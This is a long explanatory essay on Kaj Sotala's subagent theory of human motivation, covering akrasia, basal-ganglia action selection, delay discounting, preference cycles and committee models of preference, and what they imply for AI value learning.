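# Subagents, akrasia and incoherent human values: Kaj Sotala's case and what it means for AI alignment

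## What Sotala argues about human values

Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment. Procrastination is a common example. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who has written on both AI and psychology, gave a domestic one in *How many minds do you have?*, a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast. A couple keep having the same stupid argument. After many rounds, one partner decides to stay out of it next time, but when the subject comes up again, that partner gets drawn in as before.

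In a series of posts that began in 2019, Sotala explained cases like this by treating a person as a collection of subsystems with different goals. On that account, one part made the resolution and another was in charge when the subject came up. This psychological idea matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, because one approach starts by having a machine work out what a person wants. If the person's parts have different goals, there may be no single answer.

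### Utility functions and two kinds of coherence

Formal models usually represent what someone wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019) reports Sotala's example of a driver who will pay a five-dollar toll to save five minutes but won't pay ten. That driver's utility function has to value the five minutes at somewhere between five and ten dollars. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions. One condition rules out cycles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(water) > u(tea), which no numbers can satisfy. Decision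 theorists call preferences that meet the conditions coherent.

Sotala's 2019 post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* uses "coherent" differently from decision theorists. It calls an agent coherent if the agent switches strategies on learning of one that better serves its goals. Someone who does the daily chores in a slow order passes this test by adopting a quicker order on hearing of it, and fails by continuing to argue. The test doesn't involve cyclic preferences, so someone who has them, such as the tea drinker, could still pass. The two senses are easy to confuse because the post opens with the decision theorists' worry that many ways of combining several agents' preferences give no consistent ordering, then defines coherence by behaviour. An explanation of how people drop bad habits could therefore be correct even if they have no utility function.

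Value learning means building an AI that learns what people value and then acts on it. In an early scheme by Daniel Dewey, the machine assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate utility functions and takes the action with the highest weighted average score. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent probability to a driver caring mostly about time and 30 percent to the driver caring mostly about money. It scores each route under both candidates and weights the scores 70 to 30. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, a blog post that led up to a longer paper, Sotala thought this scheme was a reasonable start, but that it gave neither the machine nor its builders any way to judge whether a candidate was correct.

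Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent rewards and trains it to find the behaviour that earns the most. The inference requires an assumption about how the person chooses. A program built on the assumption that people always do what best serves their own values would infer that the couple like arguing.

### The case against "preference"

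The longer paper, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI safety. In it, Sotala complained that nobody proposing to build a value learner had a satisfactory definition of the values it was supposed to learn. The nearest candidate was the utility function. The best-known objection is that people in experiments violate the conditions for having one, but Sotala thought other problems were much worse.

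For Sotala, the worse problem is that this tradition treats a preference as a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a choice. As Sotala told Creighton, "Utility functions describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior." This has worked well for economists, who can model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons, but a machine that has to act for people in circumstances they have never met needs to know those reasons.

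Inner conflict is the first thing lost when a person's values are inferred from their choices. An addict may desire a drug and also desire not to desire it, a case Sotala takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but the addict's choices show only the first desire. Sotala's other case is a test for small children called "Less Is More". A child points at one of two trays, which hold five treats and two treats, and receives the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five and get the two, although they understand the rule. Treating that choice as a preference would imply that they want fewer treats.

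The addict is a better example of conflicting values than the children in "Less Is More". Psychologists use that task to measure executive function, roughly the ability to control one's impulses, and the simplest reading is that the children have one preference, for more treats, and can't stop themselves from reaching for the bigger tray. (Sotala presumes that the children were unhappy with the result; the experimenters did not report their reaction.) The task shows that choices can be bad evidence of what somebody wants, but it doesn't show two values in conflict.

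Preferences also leave out experience, because a ranking of options doesn't record whether a person likes what they want. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, and that an intervention can suppress either one without affecting the other. Liking is close to how good food tastes, while wanting is closer to appetite or craving. Sotala's intuition is that what people both want and like should count for more than what they merely want.

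Sotala also considers how values respond to change, using an example from American property law. The law once held that a landowner controlled the space above the land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". The aeroplane made this absurd, since every transcontinental flight would have trespassed on countless properties. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed right because it took away little that landowners cared about and made a new kind of travel possible. To derive that compromise, one has to know what the ownership was for, and not only that people preferred to own land indefinitely upwards.

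A commenter under *Desiderata* complained that Sotala was attacking a straw man, without saying how. The complaint has some merit. On the paper's own definition, a person's state is one of the inputs to a preference, so the preference can give a different answer when a thrifty driver is having a heart attack. With rich enough inputs, a preference function can fit nearly any pattern of choice, but only after the choices have been observed. Before anyone has seen how thrifty drivers choose during a heart attack, the function can't be used to work out which road to take, and that is when a value learner would need guidance.

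### Values as concepts that carry feeling

The definition Sotala offered in place of preference borrows reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which an agent gets now, and value, which is the total reward it can expect from now on. The value of a state s is V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], the expected sum of the rewards that follow if the agent starts in s and keeps to a given way of behaving. A state with no reward of its own can have a high value because it reliably leads to states that give reward.

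An animal cannot learn a separate value for every state it might be in, so it has to group states. Suppose one situation brings a reward, and a single action leads to it from each of four others. The animal benefits from treating those four as the same kind of thing, and Sotala expects evolution to have produced minds whose concepts follow such groupings. He proposes that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain stores at least part of the value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept.

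Some of the evidence for this is stronger than the rest. Sotala cites DeepMind's Atari program, which learned to represent Space Invaders screens of similar value as close together, even when they looked quite different. But the program's only task was to estimate the value of moves, so this result is unsurprising, and human concepts have many other uses. The evidence about feeling is more relevant. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste. When deprived of salt, they both want it and like it, and the wanting begins before they have tasted salt in that state. Feelings also spread from one situation to another. A person who is afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion on which someone might suggest the zoo, and so on. A reinforcement learner updates its values in much the same way, passing the value of a state back to the states that come before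 it.

Where wanting and liking diverge, Sotala mainly favored liking, arguing that wanting without liking resembles compulsion. Sotala called this a preliminary conjecture. It settles one class of inner conflicts by definition, before any machine has examined a person's values, and it might settle some of them wrongly, because people do many things out of duty that they neither enjoy nor regard as compulsions.

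### The gap, and the 2019 sequence

At the end of the paper, Sotala checked the theory against a list of criteria, one of which is that a model of values should handle inner conflict. Sotala admitted that the theory did not fully do so. It can represent a drug addict's wish to quit, as bad feeling around the concept of being a drug user, but it can't explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. To explain that, Sotala wrote, the theory would have to be combined with models in which separate mental modules pursue short-term and long-term reward, and the short-term ones sometimes overpower the others.

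The 2019 sequence reads as work on that gap, though this is an inference from comparing the two. The nearest thing to outside support is Creighton's remark that since the paper Sotala had been working on "a different approach" that views humans as multiagent systems, which could mean either a replacement for the paper's approach or a repair of it. Sotala's interest in inner parts had certainly grown. When a commenter on *Desiderata* had raised the problem of bargaining between agents at several levels, including levels below the whole person, Sotala had answered that this was mostly a matter for whatever mechanism combined people's values, and that blackmail by subagents inside a human wasn't usually much of a problem.

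Sotala's *Sequence introduction*, from January 2019, gives a motive that has more to do with self-improvement than with AI. LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, grew up around a set of essays that blamed much human irrationality on cognitive biases. Sotala thought this was the essays' biggest flaw. Biases are the natural place to look for irrationality if people are agents who act on their beliefs to achieve their goals, but Sotala called that picture a "leaky abstraction", a term from programming. An abstraction hides details so that a programmer can ignore them, and it leaks when those details cause behaviour that the abstraction doesn't predict. The picture of a person as one agent works most of the time, but it fails when, for example, someone who has resolved not to argue argues anyway.

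Spencer Greenberg, the host of the podcast, asked Sotala whether the subagent view differs from saying that a person is one roughly rational agent whose goals sometimes clash. Sotala drew no sharp line and granted that the picture of one agent with shifting goals is sometimes more useful. He wanted more than that picture because of the example of the couple, in which a person knows beforehand what their goal will be but acts on a different one once in the situation. Greenberg agreed that the single-agent picture can handle this only if goals can change on the fly and then change back. With that allowance, the two pictures describe much the same behaviour, so the case for subagents depends on whether they explain when the goals will change.

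In Sotala's usage, a subagent need not be very agent-like. The simplest example on the podcast was a cleaning robot with two programs, one that cleans and one that takes over when the battery runs low and drives back to the charger. Sotala's short reference entry on the term says that subagents can also be passive, meaning different sets of beliefs that one system consults at different times. The most careful statement is in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (Sotala, 2022), which discusses a school of therapy whose practitioners have clients talk to their parts. A case study in that literature describes a "confuser" part that distracts the client from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala doesn't believe that anything inside the client is trying to confuse them, and instead explains the part as a learned response. Confusion once happened to push a bad feeling out of awareness, a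 learning system in the brain registered the relief, and it kept triggering confusion whenever similar feelings arose. Sotala describes parts of this kind as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times.

Sotala's post on akrasia is about habits and how people change them. He describes subsystems of the mind that bid for control of behaviour, and defines akrasia as their disagreement about what to do. Alignment came up in the comments.

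### What Sotala said about alignment

In the comments, a reader asked whether anyone had thought about the implications for alignment. If people are more accurately described as subagents, the reader wrote, then "any true solution to the alignment problem" would have to respect their internal incoherence. The reader also hoped that a person might turn out to be a set of fairly simple utility functions, one for each subagent, competing in complex but predictable ways. Jan Kulveit had suggested something similar in December 2018 in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, where he wrote that utility functions may suit the mind's subsystems better than the whole mind.

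Sotala replied with what he called a few fragmented thoughts, most of them pasted in from elsewhere. The first concerned ontology, the set of things a mind uses to describe the world. Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, had observed that whatever utility function humans have seems to use a very different ontology from that of fundamental physics. People think about tables and friends, while physics describes particles. Sotala agreed and added that the ontology of human values itself "shatters into a thousand shards" of mismatched models, which different subagents hold and which serve different priorities.

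Sotala thought these models consist mostly of predictions of sensory experiences that the mind has already classed as good or bad. Knowing how people behave in company can help someone get into situations that have made them feel loved before, but the value attaches to the feeling rather than the knowledge. This keeps the 2016 theory's account of value as the expectation of reward but drops its single map. In an example from the paper, a frightened person out alone at night begins to sort the surroundings into safe and dangerous, and a familiar route home becomes repellent. If one subagent's model represents the street as the way home and another's represents it as a threat, there are two answers to how much the person values walking down it, which is a problem for a machine built to find one.

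The second fragment came from a discussion of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Sotala described two functions of ethics there. Within one mind, it supplies principles that all the subagents can broadly accept. A mind needs these because the balance of power among its subagents keeps shifting. Fear or sexual arousal temporarily gives some subagents more influence, and without standing principles they would use it to do things that the others would soon undo. Among people, ethics also supplies common rules. On this view, murder is wrong because the overwhelming majority would rather live in a society where nobody gets murdered. Sotala noted the similarity to a "moral parliament", in which ethical theories vote, but doubted that subagents care about theories at all.

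On this view, ethics is a continuing negotiation over particular problems, and Sotala concluded that ranking whole worlds from better to worse is not an especially useful aim. It is like asking whether a hammer is better than a saw, when the answer depends on the job. Different problems will bring different subagents, or different people, into the negotiation.

If Sotala is right about that, much of value learning has the wrong target, since a utility function over outcomes is a ranking of worlds. The analogy is limited, though, because a carpenter still has to pick up one tool or the other, and a powerful AI choosing between two policies will bring about one world or the other, whether or not it ranks worlds in general. Sotala's argument counts against a ranking fixed in advance and applied regardless of context. It leaves open how the negotiation should end when the parts disagree, and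 Sotala wrote the passage for a debate about ethics, not AI.

Sotala did not present any of this as a settled position. The list of fragments ended by saying that Sotala had other thoughts, too long to write out, that partly contradicted the ones above. The reader had also proposed that subagents aren't basic, and that what looks like a subagent is the brain running one general program on hidden goals and beliefs. Sotala found this very plausible but did not know how to test it against the alternative.

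## Evidence from brains and behaviour

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala offers a mechanism for predicting which subagent will be in charge at a given moment, and he borrows much of it from neuroscience.

### How subsystems compete

Different brain systems can send conflicting commands to the muscles, and only one command can get through at a time. On the model Sotala uses, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, settle the conflict. Each system sends them bids for or against an action. The basal ganglia inhibit the losing systems, which strengthens the leading bid until one action dominates and the body carries it out. Sotala imagines someone eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park, where the hunger system's successful bids suppress the threat system during the meal. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system's bid jumps,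 the basal ganglia start suppressing hunger instead, and the diner runs.

The strength of a bid partly reflects the subsystem's estimate of the probability that its action is best. Other mechanisms then weight each bid by how important that subsystem's concern is in the situation, so immediate survival usually outranks creative exploration.

Sotala's example is a habit of checking social media when bored. On reflection, the person thinks it would be better to let their mind wander, as it used to, because that produced ideas and motivation. But checking the phone is rewarding enough each time to keep the habit going. The calculation below uses invented numbers and multiplies each subsystem's probability by its weight.

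| | Habit: look at the phone | Planning: let the mind wander | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Planning wins |
| Stressed | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Habit wins |

The probabilities are the same in both rows. Stress changes only the weights, so this person can sincerely resolve to leave the phone alone and then pick it up an hour later without changing their mind about anything.

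The model also implies a way to break the habit. The person first practises noticing the impulse to reach for the phone, perhaps for several weeks. Noticing it gives the planning system a chance to bid for something else, such as paying attention to pleasant sensations in the body. If that feels better than the phone, reinforcement gradually gives the new habit's bids more weight, until they win without help from the planning system. Vividly imagining a good outcome can bring in further bids, but only from subsystems that find the outcome believable.

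### Protectors

Protectors are subagents that block actions resembling past disasters, and their bids carry extra weight. Sotala took the idea from Internal Family Systems therapy. If, again with invented numbers, a protector gives its action only a 0.2 probability of being best but has a weight of 5, its bid is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. This beats the calm planner's bid of 0.72.

Sotala illustrates how protectors accumulate with a character called Eric, who learns as a child that disagreeing with people is unsafe. Eric develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever people ask. In adulthood this leaves him no time for his own needs, but saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for something. Because that doesn't always work, a third protector produces exhaustion and depression, which give Eric a socially acceptable excuse for breaking his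 promises. Each new protector corrects a problem caused by the previous one. The planning system might eventually have found a better solution, but it has no direct access to what the first protector is afraid of, and any protector can overrule it.

Sotala infers from this that changing a behaviour requires three conditions: the mind as a whole has to find it sufficiently probable that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted subagent can be blocking it, and the person needs enough slack in their life to try it. Eric may meet none of these conditions.

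Sotala writes that the weighting of bids amounts to "an implicit expected utility calculation", and that people keep bad habits because the system as a whole isn't convinced that changing would be better. If so, akrasia can be coherent for the whole system, even though it feels like failure to the part that made the resolution. The system passes the post's own test of coherence because it has not accepted that there is a better strategy to switch to. That makes it hard to say what would count as incoherence. Sotala's clearest candidate is a person whose protectors set each other off and leave no room for planning, usually under severe stress or in an environment the protectors were not built for.

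Sotala says that evolution and culture set the system's weights to maximise genetic fitness on average. The utility it calculates may therefore not be the person's own. A machine that recovered those weights exactly would have learned why the person looks at the phone, but it might still be wrong to hand them the phone. Whether a richer utility function could represent weights that shift with stress is a separate, formal question.

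### Habit and planning

The best-supported part of the mechanism is the division between habit and planning. Sotala relies on a review by Redgrave, Rodriguez, Smith and colleagues (2010), *Goal-directed and habitual control in the basal ganglia*. Planned, or goal-directed, behaviour depends on the value of the expected outcome, while a habit is a response to a cue and is largely unaffected by that value. Experimenters can tell them apart by making a reward less valuable. An animal acting on a plan then works less for it, while an animal acting on habit keeps working.

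Redgrave and colleagues list several conditions that shift control between planning and habit. Long practice favours habit. Surprise favours planning, but the switch takes time, which is one reason several countries ban drivers from using mobile phones. Animals that get food after a certain number of responses tend to stay goal-directed, while those that get it for the first response after some interval tend to form habits, because the link between effort and reward is looser. Stress also favours habit, and rats under chronic stress fail to adjust their behaviour when the outcome loses value or no longer depends on what they do.

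These findings are good evidence for the direction of the shift in the phone example, but not for any particular weights. Applying results from stressed rats to bored people is also a considerable extrapolation. Redgrave and colleagues attribute the effect of stress to the need to act quickly. Sotala adds that a bad mood may be a sign that things are going worse than expected and that something may be generally wrong, in which case it makes sense to stick with what has worked before. This is plausible for an animal that is finding less fruit than usual, but it is less obviously a good reason for a person to open social media.

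In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan treated the brain's choice between habit and planning as a problem in reinforcement learning. Planning takes more computation than habit, but it makes better use of experience and adapts faster. They proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's predictions are and gives control to the one likely to be more accurate. Their theory accounted for many existing experiments, but the paper reported no new ones. Sotala took from the theory the more general suggestion that a learning system might track which subagents predict best in each situation and give their bids more weight.

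That extension obscures the difference between conflicting estimates and conflicting goals. In the theory of Daw and colleagues, both systems estimate how much reward an action will bring, and they disagree only because one has out-of-date estimates or too little experience. Much of what Sotala says about stubborn habits fits this reading. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while people know about its harms from articles; distant rewards may never arrive; checking the phone usually wastes time but occasionally turns up something excellent. These are reasons to be unsure which action is better. If most akrasia is like this, a value learner could treat the habit as a mistake about what the person wants, without having to choose between two sets of values. The experiments on habit are therefore much better evidence for several controllers than for several sets of goals.

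Neuroscientists also disagree about how far the controllers compete. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, describes competition as the consensus but argues that habits and planned actions also collaborate, as when an experienced driver steers by habit while deciding where to go. Action selection is more complicated than the strongest bid winning. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection*, a 2023 study, recorded and manipulated neurons in mice that were making choices. One pathway through the basal ganglia had a linear effect on choice. The other pathway's effect rose and then fell as activity increased, and it depended on the inputs and the state of the network. Neither of the two leading models could explain this, so Sotala's auction is at best a rough summary of how brains select actions.

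### One valuation system or two

Research on reward bears more directly on whether people have conflicting goals. Sotala's 2016 theory could explain addiction only if short-term and long-term reward had separate modules, and for a time brain imaging seemed to show that they did.

In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people who were choosing between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks, and each participant received one of their choices. When one option was money that same day, areas associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active than when both options were in the future. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active whatever the delay, and were more active than the reward areas when people turned down immediate money for a later sum. The researchers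 concluded that one system drives impatience and another makes patience possible.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, found a single value signal instead. They used each person's choices to estimate how much a delayed reward was worth to that person. The usual formula for this subjective value is V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed subjective value for both immediate and delayed rewards. A single signal could also produce the earlier result, because people value money more when they can have it today.

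The formula can produce broken resolutions without a second system. Suppose k is 0.2 per day, another invented number. Ten dollars today is worth 10, and eleven dollars tomorrow is worth 11/1.2, or about 9.2, so the person takes the ten. If both options are moved a year into the future, they are worth about 0.135 and 0.148, so the person prefers to wait for the eleven. This person will plan to wait but take the ten dollars when the day comes. The formula is therefore a serious alternative to subagents as an explanation of procrastination, although on its own it doesn't explain why stress should make a difference.

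The most thorough comparison so far favours the single signal. In *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026) pooled 80 imaging studies with 3,235 participants and checked which effects turned up in the same places in the brain. Of the 24 analyses that looked for signals of subjective value, 15 reported a peak close to the same point in the striatum. The two-system theory predicts that reward areas will be more active when people choose the sooner sum, and control areas when they choose the later one, but the meta-analysis found neither pattern. The largest cluster for patient choices was in the motor cortex, probably because most of the studies behind it had people choose the later sum with the middle finger and the sooner one with the index finger.

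The method leaves out studies that found no significant effect, which makes the result more striking. Lakhani and colleagues found 20 such studies for impatient choices and 15 for patient choices, but only two for subjective value. A smaller meta-analysis, with 3 to 13 experiments per comparison, had found the effects that the two-system theory predicts. Joseph Kable is an author of the new meta-analysis and so a party to the dispute, but the team registered its protocol in advance, and the result held both with a second statistical method and after they excluded psychiatric patients.

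Part of McClure's finding has held up. Across nine analyses, choices that included an immediate reward reliably activated part of the value network. *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015) had found something similar when people classified rewards without choosing between them. Reward areas showed no difference in activity between delays of 10 and 100 days, although the participants may have ignored the difference because it had no consequences for them. The brain therefore seems to treat immediate rewards differently, but without a separate system for them.

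This counts against the specific pair of modules that Sotala used in his 2016 theory. It counts less against the bidding model, because bids from many sources have to be compared somewhere, and a common value signal is roughly what one would expect there. But a single agent would also have such a signal, so the scans can't be used to tell which is right. They also average over large groups of neurons and, in this meta-analysis, cover only choices about money. Even with a common signal, people may compute value in different ways. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* (2024) distinguishes people who compare whole options from people who compare them attribute by attribute, amount against amount and delay against delay.

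### Bids or evidence

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2021) presented *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* as an alternative to Sotala's account. In his account, the basal ganglia receive evidence about what to do from three processes: a standing presumption in favour of staying still, a process that favours whatever has been most rewarding in the past, and conscious reasoning. The basal ganglia combine this evidence much as the brain combines ambiguous sights and sounds into a perception. A student plays computer games instead of doing homework because games have been rewarding every time, but does the homework when the teacher threatens to fail them, because the threat strengthens the case for it.

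Alexander thinks dopamine represents the strength of the evidence. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, where much of conscious reasoning happens, and they help people study. Antipsychotics lower it, and at very high doses, which doctors no longer use, patients may sit motionless without eating or shifting position to avoid sores. These drug effects give some support to the idea of a common measure of strength, whether one calls it evidence or a bid.

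Alexander objected that reconciling subagents works much better in therapy books than in real life, and that it is hard to see what childhood trauma could have made anyone's subagents so averse to doing the dishes. The second objection is a good one against protectors, but it doesn't apply to the bidding model, which can explain unwashed dishes by the fact that washing them has never been very enjoyable.

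Sotala replied that he wasn't sure the two models differed much. Both have brain systems competing for control through the basal ganglia, and if a system signals that fleeing is "the best thing to do right now", it already takes utility into account as well as probability. He saw no difficulty in adding dopamine to his own version. Another commenter, johnswentworth, pointed out that an internal market can carry out a Bayesian calculation, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

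Sotala seems to be right about this. His remaining difference with Alexander is one of emphasis, but it matters for value learning. In Alexander's version, every process supplies evidence about a single quantity, the value of an action, whereas Sotala's subsystems represent different concerns. Alexander moved closer to Sotala in a later post, *Willpower, Human and Machine*, which describes a planning module that competes with lower-level instincts. Whether the module wins depends partly on how it has been reinforced in the past. Alexander was unsure how true this account was, and added that AI systems trained in a similar way might also suffer from weakness of will.

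### Whether the parts are agents

PJ Eby, a self-help writer and longtime LessWrong commenter, accepted that parts of the mind conflict but saw no need to assume that they are agents. On his account, people learn rules of the form "in this situation, feel that", and several can be active at once. He thought that talk of agents makes people treat parts of themselves as enemies, or negotiate with what is only a learned reaction. It also lets them explain any behaviour by postulating a part that wants it, whereas someone who proposes a rule has to say what triggers it and how the person learned it, and can turn out to be wrong.

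Sotala replied in October 2019 and conceded most of this. He wrote that a part that scans for threats can also be described as a stored record of danger cues with a response attached, much as he later described the "confuser" part. He thought the second description showed how the first was implemented, and that "agent" was a convenient shorthand for people who understood this. He had meant to contrast a mind that has one unified, top-down system with a mind that has many separate learning mechanisms, and he thought Eby's rules belonged to the second kind. Eby replied that implementation matters if the aim is to explain the mind, and that Sotala's answer supported his own point. Sotala largely agreed.

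Eby is more convincing here, and this matters for alignment. If parts were small agents, it might make sense to consult each of them about what the person wants. But there is no obvious reason to consult a stored reaction to a childhood punishment, though it may be a clue to something the person cares about, such as not being humiliated.

Therapy is doubtful as independent evidence for subagents. Many people find that talking to their parts helps, but testimony about this conflicts. Sotala answered Alexander's complaint by saying that, in his experience, the methods work roughly as well as the books suggest, although some problems return in another form and some take years. He called this evidence anecdotal, and Alexander gave no data for his side.

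Even a large trial showing that Internal Family Systems is effective would not show that clients have parts. Sotala himself thinks it works because a client recalls a painful memory while feeling calm, and the brain revises its prediction that the memory will be unbearable. That could happen whether or not the client pictured the memory as belonging to a part. Some therapists who use the method treat parts as metaphors and report that it still works, and Eby pointed out that therapies that never mention parts work too.

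Clients' reports of meeting their parts don't settle the matter either. In *What Is Going On In IFS?*, Alexander gives the example of a client who looks inward for whatever is sabotaging a relationship and finds a snake called Sabby, who has been protecting the client from heartbreak. The client is supposed to discover Sabby rather than invent her, but the therapist has just asked the client to look for a part. Eby warned that people who start thinking in terms of almost any model of the mind can come to behave as though it were true. A more informative trial would give two groups the same exercises with the same memories, but mention parts to only one.

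## What formal results say about combining subagents

A person made of several parts with different goals could still have a utility function. Whether they do depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the parts' wishes into one decision. The simplest rule that works is a weighted sum, in which each part scores every option, each score is multiplied by a fixed weight, and the total is the person's utility. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the person and all the parts meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the person is indifferent between two options whenever every part is, then the person's utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities.

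### Majority votes and circular choices

Majority voting among subagents may not produce a utility function. Suppose someone is choosing between three marriage partners, x, y and z, and has one subagent that cares about intelligence, one that cares about beauty and one that cares about wealth.

| Subagent | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
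| Wealth | z | x | y |

The intelligence and wealth subagents prefer x to y, intelligence and beauty prefer y to z, and beauty and wealth prefer z to x, so each vote is decided two to one. Each subagent has a consistent ranking, but the person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and no utility function can represent that. The outcome also depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between x and y and the second is between the winner and z, the person marries z, while starting with y and z leads to x.

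Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem extends the problem to other rules. With three or more options, no rule for combining the members' rankings into a group ranking can do all four of the following: give a consistent ranking whatever the members' rankings are, put x above y if every member does, order x and y using only the members' rankings of those two, and let no single member dictate the result.

Every rule the theorem covers fails for some combination of rankings, but subagents that mostly agree may never reach one, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular mind has cyclic preferences. It also covers only rules that ignore how strongly each subagent feels. Bids in Sotala's model have strengths, and ordering actions by their strongest bid gives a consistent ranking at any one moment. The ranking changes when stress changes the weights, but a change over time is a different problem from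 a cycle.

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for cyclic preferences within individuals, using the three marriage partners above. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes how May showed 62 college students the partners two at a time, on separate occasions, and did not let them say they were indifferent. Seventeen students (27 percent) chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May attributed this to their picking whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately.

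Chance alone doesn't explain this. Students who tossed a coin for each pair would have produced about as many cycles, but half of those cycles would have run the other way. The result could also arise if each student judged each pair on a single criterion, picked at random for that pair. The chance of preferring x to y would then be two in three, and likewise for y over z and z over x, so the chance of May's cycle would be (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. The reverse cycle would have a chance of under 4 percent. We therefore can't tell from May's count whether the students' choices came from an internal majority vote or from one concern at a time, which is closer to Sotala's picture.

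Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this argument in general form in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). In their example, a student meets an adviser three times a week and offers a choice of two places each time. The adviser always picks the place closer to that day's classroom. Over many meetings, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. These choices look circular because the classroom changes, but each day's ranking is consistent.

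The explanation is testable, because varying but consistent rankings can't produce every pattern of choice. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, they must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Someone who chose x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent of the time, and x over z only 70 percent of the time would score 1.1 and break the limit, although this person looks more consistent than the adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of group data, including May's. Twelve broke the limits, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce. They relied less on these results than on experiments in which one person made the same choices many times, because people's answers could influence each other in some of the group studies, but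 they reached the same conclusion from both.

Moscati describes an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. The students produced 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 percent of the first set did not recur. Rose attributed those to carelessness and the rest to crimes the students considered about equally bad.

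Some cycles may be real rather than apparent. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed pairs of lotteries that they expected to produce cycles, and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern even after they allowed for consistent preferences that vary. But people seem to show true cycles only when given unusual options. Switching between several consistent rankings is enough to explain most of the evidence, and that explanation fits a single agent whose mood changes as well as it fits subagents.

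### A committee with vetoes

In 2019 John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agency on LessWrong, described a way of combining subagents that never produces circular preferences but doesn't always produce a utility function. In his example, the subagents form a committee that orders pizza, and either of its two members can veto any change. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. If the committee has a plain cheese pizza, it will accept either topping, and then the other as well. But it won't swap one topping for the other, because the member who wants the topping being removed will veto the change.

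Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. The committee keeps whichever topping it has, whereas someone indifferent between the two would swap in either direction. Nobody can exploit the committee through a cycle of trades, because each trade it accepts leaves some member better off and none worse off.

Wentworth's main result is that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. The pizza committee needs two, but some patterns of preference among n options need n/2, and an infinite set of options may need infinitely many. A person with preferences over a million situations might therefore need a committee of half a million, and few of its members would resemble what a psychologist would call a part. Wentworth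 proved the result only for choices without uncertainty. Economists had already proved a similar result for gambles. An agent that meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except completeness acts as though it consults a set of utility functions and prefers one gamble to another only when they all agree.

The committee can also model preferences that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, one for each route, which makes the preferences consistent. The traveller can't move from one New York to the other, so there is no preference between them. Similarly, a financial market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, who will never vote to redistribute it.

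Wentworth took this as theoretical support for subagents in people. He guessed that an AI able to read preferences from a complete brain scan would find several optimisers negotiating rather than one. The theorem shows that a committee could produce certain behaviour, but a single mechanism biased against change could produce it too, so the theorem doesn't establish that he is right.

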